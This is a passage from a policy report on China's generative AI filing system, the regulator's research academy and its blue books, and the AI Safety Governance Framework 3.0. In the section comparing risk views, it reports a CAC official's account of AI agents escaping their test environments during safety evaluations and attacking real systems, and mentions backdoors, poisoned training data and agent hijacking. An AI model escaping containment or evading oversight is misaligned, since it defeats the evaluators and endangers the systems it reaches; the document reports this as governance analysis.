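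The academy's 2026 blue book counts 924 filed services and 573 registered applications "as of June 2026", according to 吴 (2026) in *2026年世界互联网大会蓝皮书发布*. Both figures are slightly below the CAC's totals for 30 June. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* gives the additions for January and February, and another Digital Policy Alert entry gives those for March and April. Added to the December totals, they make 868 filed services and 530 registered applications at the end of April. The academy's figures fall between the April and June totals, so they most likely date from late May or early June, which probably explains the gap. They match none of the CAC's two-monthly totals, so the academy may have taken them from the regulator's internal records or added up announcements by local offices.

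All these numbers are counts of services, and one company can have several. They are also cumulative, so they don't show how many services still operate. The CAC's notices don't include the number of applications that failed or that companies abandoned, so outsiders can't work out how hard it is to pass.

### What filing achieves

Filing gives the regulator a contact, a technical description and a chance to test a chatbot before the public uses it, but the public learns much less. The list that the CAC released in April 2024 gave a model's name, the company that filed it, its location and its number, according to DataGuidance's *China: CAC announces the release of registered information on generative AI services*. Entries in the older algorithm registry describe how the algorithm works, so the CAC publishes less about generative AI products even though it asks more of the companies that make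 them. The list has no test scores, so outsiders can't compare two filed models or check whether filing makes chatbots safer.

Officials and app stores can also check the number easily. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against misuse of AI, with unfiled and unregistered models among its targets. The CAC reported acting against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase, including websites, apps and agents, according to *人工智能月刊* (July 2026), a digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. That total also includes products with poor filters or missing labels, so it isn't a count of companies that skipped filing. Huawei added a check of filings and AI labels to its app store.

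### Is filing a licence?

On paper, filing is not a licence. The interim measures mention licences only in Article 23, which requires providers to obtain any licence mandated by another law or State Council regulation. The CAC also had a legal reason to avoid the word, because under China's Administrative Licensing Law a departmental rule cannot create a new licence.

In practice, as McLellan and colleagues wrote in 2024, regulators treat the procedures "more like a licensing regime than a simple registration". Regulators withhold acceptance until they are satisfied that a model is safe. The Guangzhou guide supports this, since officials test the model itself and can make a company start again.

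In November 2024 a senior CAC official told the Financial Times that foreign companies faced a "difficult and long process" if they used their own models, but a simple one if they used Chinese models that already had approval (MacRumors, *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China*, 2024). Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, was still unavailable in China in March 2026. When a software fault briefly let some users there switch it on, Apple fixed the fault and said it was engaged in the regulatory process (Ma, *Apple fixes glitch that enabled Apple Intelligence access in China*, 2026).

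On 15 July the CAC listed Apple Intelligence and six other phone services as having completed filing. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) called this "regulatory approval". In November Apple also completed filing for tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Apple, one of the world's richest companies, treated filing as a step to take before launch, though some of the delay may have come from its search for Chinese partners or from tensions between China and the United States.

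Algorithm filing is close to an ordinary registration, because a company can launch first and the authorities must accept the filing if the papers are complete. Filing a new generative AI model for public use is in effect applying for a licence. Registering an app built on a filed model falls between the two, since the company skips the full assessment but still needs a number from the local office.

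Calling the process a filing rather than a licence affects what a company can do if it is refused. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, an agency normally has 20 working days to decide, which it can extend by ten, and must give written reasons for a refusal and tell the applicant how to appeal. Banyan can't count on these protections for its model. Even Beijing's improved average of two months would exceed the law's normal limit for a licence.

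## What the academy writes about AI, and how it relates to the rules

The academy writes about AI most regularly in its two blue books, which come out each November. They cover the whole internet, from infrastructure to online culture, so AI is one subject among many. The academy also helped write a technical framework on AI safety in 2026, and one of its officials explained it on state television.

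### The blue books

The academy leads the writing under explicit political guidance. The CAC's notice on the 2026 edition, carried by 新华网, calls Xi Jinping's thinking on building China into a "cyber power" (网络强国) the "scientific guide" for the China volume. The notice doesn't explain where the academy gets its data or who else contributes. Both volumes open with an overview and a forecast. The China volume then has chapters on subjects such as the digital economy and online content, and the world volume covers regions as well as sectors.

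AI became more prominent between the last two editions, at least in the official summaries. A summary of the 2025 edition in China Daily (2025) lists AI in one sentence with blockchain and quantum computing, as technologies with "significant empowering effects". A year later the CAC presented AI as one of three main features of each volume. The China volume now covers AI policy, industrial use, the AI industry itself and safety governance. The world volume describes governments writing AI into national strategies, making rules for it and competing to lead in it.

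The academy is optimistic about adoption. In the 2025 edition it expected AI to spread faster into daily life and to become a core driver of upgrading in the real economy, according to a news report also in China Daily (2025). It noted that language models had become much better at reasoning, and that major economies were paying more attention to "embodied intelligence", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. The 2026 edition has more numbers, some of which 吴 reports:

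| Subject | Figure in the 2026 blue books |
|---|---|
| Chinese market for business AI agents, 2025 | 21.2 billion yuan (about US$3 billion) |
| Chinese market for embodied intelligence, 2025 | About 915 billion yuan (about US$130 billion) |
| Tokens that AI models in China handled per day, March 2026 | 140 trillion |
| AI's contribution to the world economy by 2030 | US$22.3 trillion |

Tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. A daily total of 140 trillion is about 100,000 per person in China, so much of it probably comes from software that calls models automatically. The academy says the total grew more than a thousandfold in two years.

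According to 吴, the $22.3 trillion forecast for 2030 would be 3.7 percent of the world's economic output that year. Together, the two numbers imply an implausible world economy of about $600 trillion, around five times its present size. The dollar figure is more likely a total over several years, and the mistake may be in the press report rather than the book.

On global governance, the academy follows the government's line. In 2025 it advised countries to cooperate on AI "on the basis of respecting sovereignty and development interests", meaning that each state should set its own rules and nobody should use safety as a reason to hold back another country's industry. In the 2026 world volume, the academy also warns that an "intelligence gap" (智能鸿沟) is widening the digital divide between countries.

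Some of the praise for China in the coverage comes from outside the academy. 吴 quotes Cyrus Hodes, the founder of an AI safety association, alongside the academy's findings, and Hodes credited China with a leading role in AI governance. The academy similarly claims in the China volume that Chinese ideas about cyberspace have won wide international recognition.

The blue books are useful but one-sided reports on how the rules are working. The counts of filed and registered AI services are the most concrete results in the summaries, and most of the rest is general approval. In the 2025 edition, for instance, the academy found that the legal system for cyberspace had "further improved" and that the platform economy had grown "in an orderly manner". The summaries contain no figures for refused filings, fines or users' complaints, which readers would need to judge whether the rules work. An institute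 under the regulator has little reason to publish such figures unless the regulator wants them published.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The best evidence that the academy does drafting work comes from the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the standards committee, released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. According to the CAC's notice, in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee organised the academy, the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, and other institutes and companies to research and write this version under the CAC's guidance.

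The notice lists the academy first. The order of names in Chinese official documents often reflects rank or the size of a contribution. The academy may have done most of the work, or the committee may have put the CAC's own institutes at the top.

The framework is a guide to AI risks and possible responses to them. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an issue of a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes version 1.0, from September 2024, as a governance "toolbox" and not a new hard law. That version sorted risks into three classes:

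- Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as biased training data or decisions that nobody can explain.
- Application risks come from how people use AI, and include deepfake scams and failures in critical infrastructure.
- Derivative risks are wider effects on society and the environment, such as lost jobs, heavy electricity use and, at the extreme, an AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control.

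Version 2.0, from September 2025, was more practical, with over 30 measures for the stages of an AI system's life, from research to everyday use. For example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, and operators should keep logs and watermark what the system produces. The technical safeguards also include kill switches.

Version 3.0 still classifies risks and matches them with technical and administrative responses. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report, highlights the new version's wider coverage, which runs from data and algorithms to applications and the supply chain. Version 3.0 also puts more weight on grading risks, so that stricter measures apply to more serious ones. Under the framework, companies should build safety into every stage of a product, including its withdrawal from the market.

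Judging by the official announcements, the academy became involved in this only recently. When the CAC announced version 2.0, it credited the national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT/CC), not the academy, with organising the drafting. It also mentioned other research institutes without naming them, so the academy may have been among them.

Companies don't have to follow the framework, but TC260's technical documents can later become national standards, as happened with its safety tests for chatbots. If parts of version 3.0 become standards too, the academy will have helped to write requirements that companies can't easily avoid.

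### An academy official on the framework

Li Yangchun, deputy head of the academy's institute for informatization research, explained version 3.0 in the television report. Li said tests should change as the technology changes, with periodic assessments and emergency tests throughout a system's life. Li also said companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should carry out spot checks.

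The first and last layers resemble the filing process for generative AI. Third-party verification would add an outside check. Li does not specify in these comments who the third parties would be or whether companies would have to use them.

Li also defended China's approach more broadly, arguing that "sandboxes", in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, give them room to make and correct mistakes. Regulators keep revising the framework as AI develops, which Li compared to running alongside it. Li added that China cares about helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, a theme close to the blue books' warning about an intelligence gap.

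Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, was more critical in the same report. Wang said China still lacked regular professional testing for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safety guardrails. Wang also wanted better coordination where AI safety overlaps with data security and personal information. The two officials spoke only briefly, so the difference may come from the questions they were asked or from the editing, but Wang's comments are more useful for identifying the system's weaknesses.

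### How the academy and the regulator describe AI risks

The CAC has described the dangers of AI in more detail than the academy has in the blue book summaries. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five risks at a press conference, which 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports:

1. AI has technical weaknesses that developers can't fully remove. Its reasoning is opaque, small changes to an input can cause errors, and biased data can lead to discriminatory answers.
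2. Sudden jumps in ability are upsetting established methods of cybersecurity and create an extreme risk of losing control.
3. AI agents can now carry out harmful actions, whereas earlier systems could only produce harmful content.
4. People can misuse AI to spread illegal or misleading information or to do dangerous biological research. Wang also put job losses under this heading.
5. Some countries practise "technological hegemony", for example through export controls.

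The table below groups these risks by theme and lists them alongside the academy's statements and the framework. The academy's column is based on the official and press summaries of the blue books, and the last column is based on Geopolitechs' account of versions 1.0 and 2.0.

| Theme | The academy | The CAC's Wang Lihong | The framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content and ideology | Approval of a "well-regulated" cyberspace | Illegal and misleading content; foreign values in training data | False or misleading output |
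| Data | Use of public data; data flows across borders | Biased training data | Biased training data; leaks of personal data |
| Misuse | A general warning about AI risks | Cyberattacks; dangerous biological research | Deepfakes; scams; knowledge of nuclear and biological weapons |
| Foreign technology | Sovereignty; competition between states; the intelligence gap | Export controls and "technological hegemony" | Flaws in chips and software; supply-chain security |
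| Loss of control | No specific mention | Agents that escape tests and attack real systems | AI that becomes self-aware; kill switches |

The widest difference is over loss of control. Wang Lihong referred to recent cases at several large technology companies in which AI agents escaped their test environments during safety evaluations and attacked real systems outside. The summaries of the blue books contain nothing comparable. The academy did help write version 3.0 of a framework that has included loss of control from the start, so this absence doesn't mean that it dismisses the danger.

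The two bodies also present agents differently. The academy's 2026 figures show a fast-growing market for them, while Wang described OpenClaw, an agent that became popular early in 2026 and can run commands on a user's computer, as a serious security hazard. Wang said an attacker who takes over such an agent could use it to steal secrets or break into a network.

The academy's and Wang's views are closest on foreign technology, although the academy's language is milder. Wang accused unnamed countries of publishing inaccurate test reports to discredit other countries' models, and of using their larger stock of training text to spread their values. The academy writes about sovereignty and unequal development instead. The setting may explain some of the difference, because the academy releases the blue books at an international conference where China wants to attract partners, while Wang spoke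 at a domestic event on cybersecurity.

### Explaining the rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) often publishes articles that explain new rules, many of them in a series called "expert interpretation" (专家解读). One such article, *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, appeared on 3 March 2022, two days after the recommendation provisions took effect. The English translation lists no author.

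The author defends the provisions on legal grounds, arguing that they combine ethics with law, involve companies and citizens as well as the state, treat algorithms differently according to their risks, and balance security with development. The author describes filing as a flexible tool for collecting information, informing the public and encouraging companies to govern themselves. The author also notes that the final Article 7, unlike the draft, requires companies to set up ethics reviews.

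It is hard to find signed articles by the academy's staff on the recommendation provisions, the deep synthesis provisions or the interim measures. Some may well exist, most likely in 《中国网信》 or in the CAC's series. The academy does explain official documents to the public, as Li did in a television interview, but that interview was about a voluntary framework, not one of the three rules. The academy also helps explain policy less directly through 《中国网信》, where the CAC's leaders set out their policies.

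### Advising on the rules

Any advice from the academy on the first two rules would have come after the Party had decided to act. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee published an outline on building a law-based society, which Sheehan identifies as the first Party document to call specifically for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. In September 2021 the CAC and eight other bodies issued general guidance on regulating algorithms up to 2024. The academy could still have influenced how officials defined an algorithm or which duties they gave companies, but probably not whether there would be rules.

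Sheehan's 2023 summary of who contributes ideas to Chinese AI rules lists CAICT, the industry ministry's institute, and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance as notable institutes. It doesn't mention the academy. In the subtitle of a 2024 study, Sheehan credits no government institute with shaping the rules, only face-swap apps, investigative journalism and "corporate thought leadership".

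However, Sheehan's method may miss any influence from an institute like the academy. Sheehan traces the terms and requirements in a finished rule back through state media, academic debate and company publications. This works well for Tencent, which published its case for the term "deep synthesis". But a memo from the academy to the CAC would be hard to trace this way, because Chinese institutes often write unpublished reports for officials. The academy also has less need than a company or a university to argue its case in public, because it is part of the CAC's own system.

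There is other evidence against a large role. The academy isn't among the drafters of the national standard for testing generative AI, although that was technical work on carrying out the interim measures. It also isn't among the fifteen institutions that wrote the World Internet Conference's 2024 report on global AI governance. This second absence is weak evidence about domestic rules, but it is surprising because the academy releases its blue books at the same conference every year.

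Geopolitechs' author thought in 2025 that much of the academic debate on AI governance had little influence on policy, and that the CAC was keeping its influence through TC260's yearly updates to the framework. If that is right, work on the framework matters more than published articles. The academy now takes part in that work, and its role in version 3.0 shows that by 2026 the CAC trusted it to help draft a policy document on AI. This is not evidence that the academy helped with the three main rules, because the CAC had finished them by July 2023.

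Advice on a rule is hard to trace. For example, the CAC added the ethics reviews in Article 7 between August and December 2021, but the public record doesn't show whether the academy, another ministry, a university or a member of the public commenting on the draft persuaded it to. Chinese researchers' official biographies often list the laws and rules they helped to write, so a biography of someone at the academy could still partly answer this.
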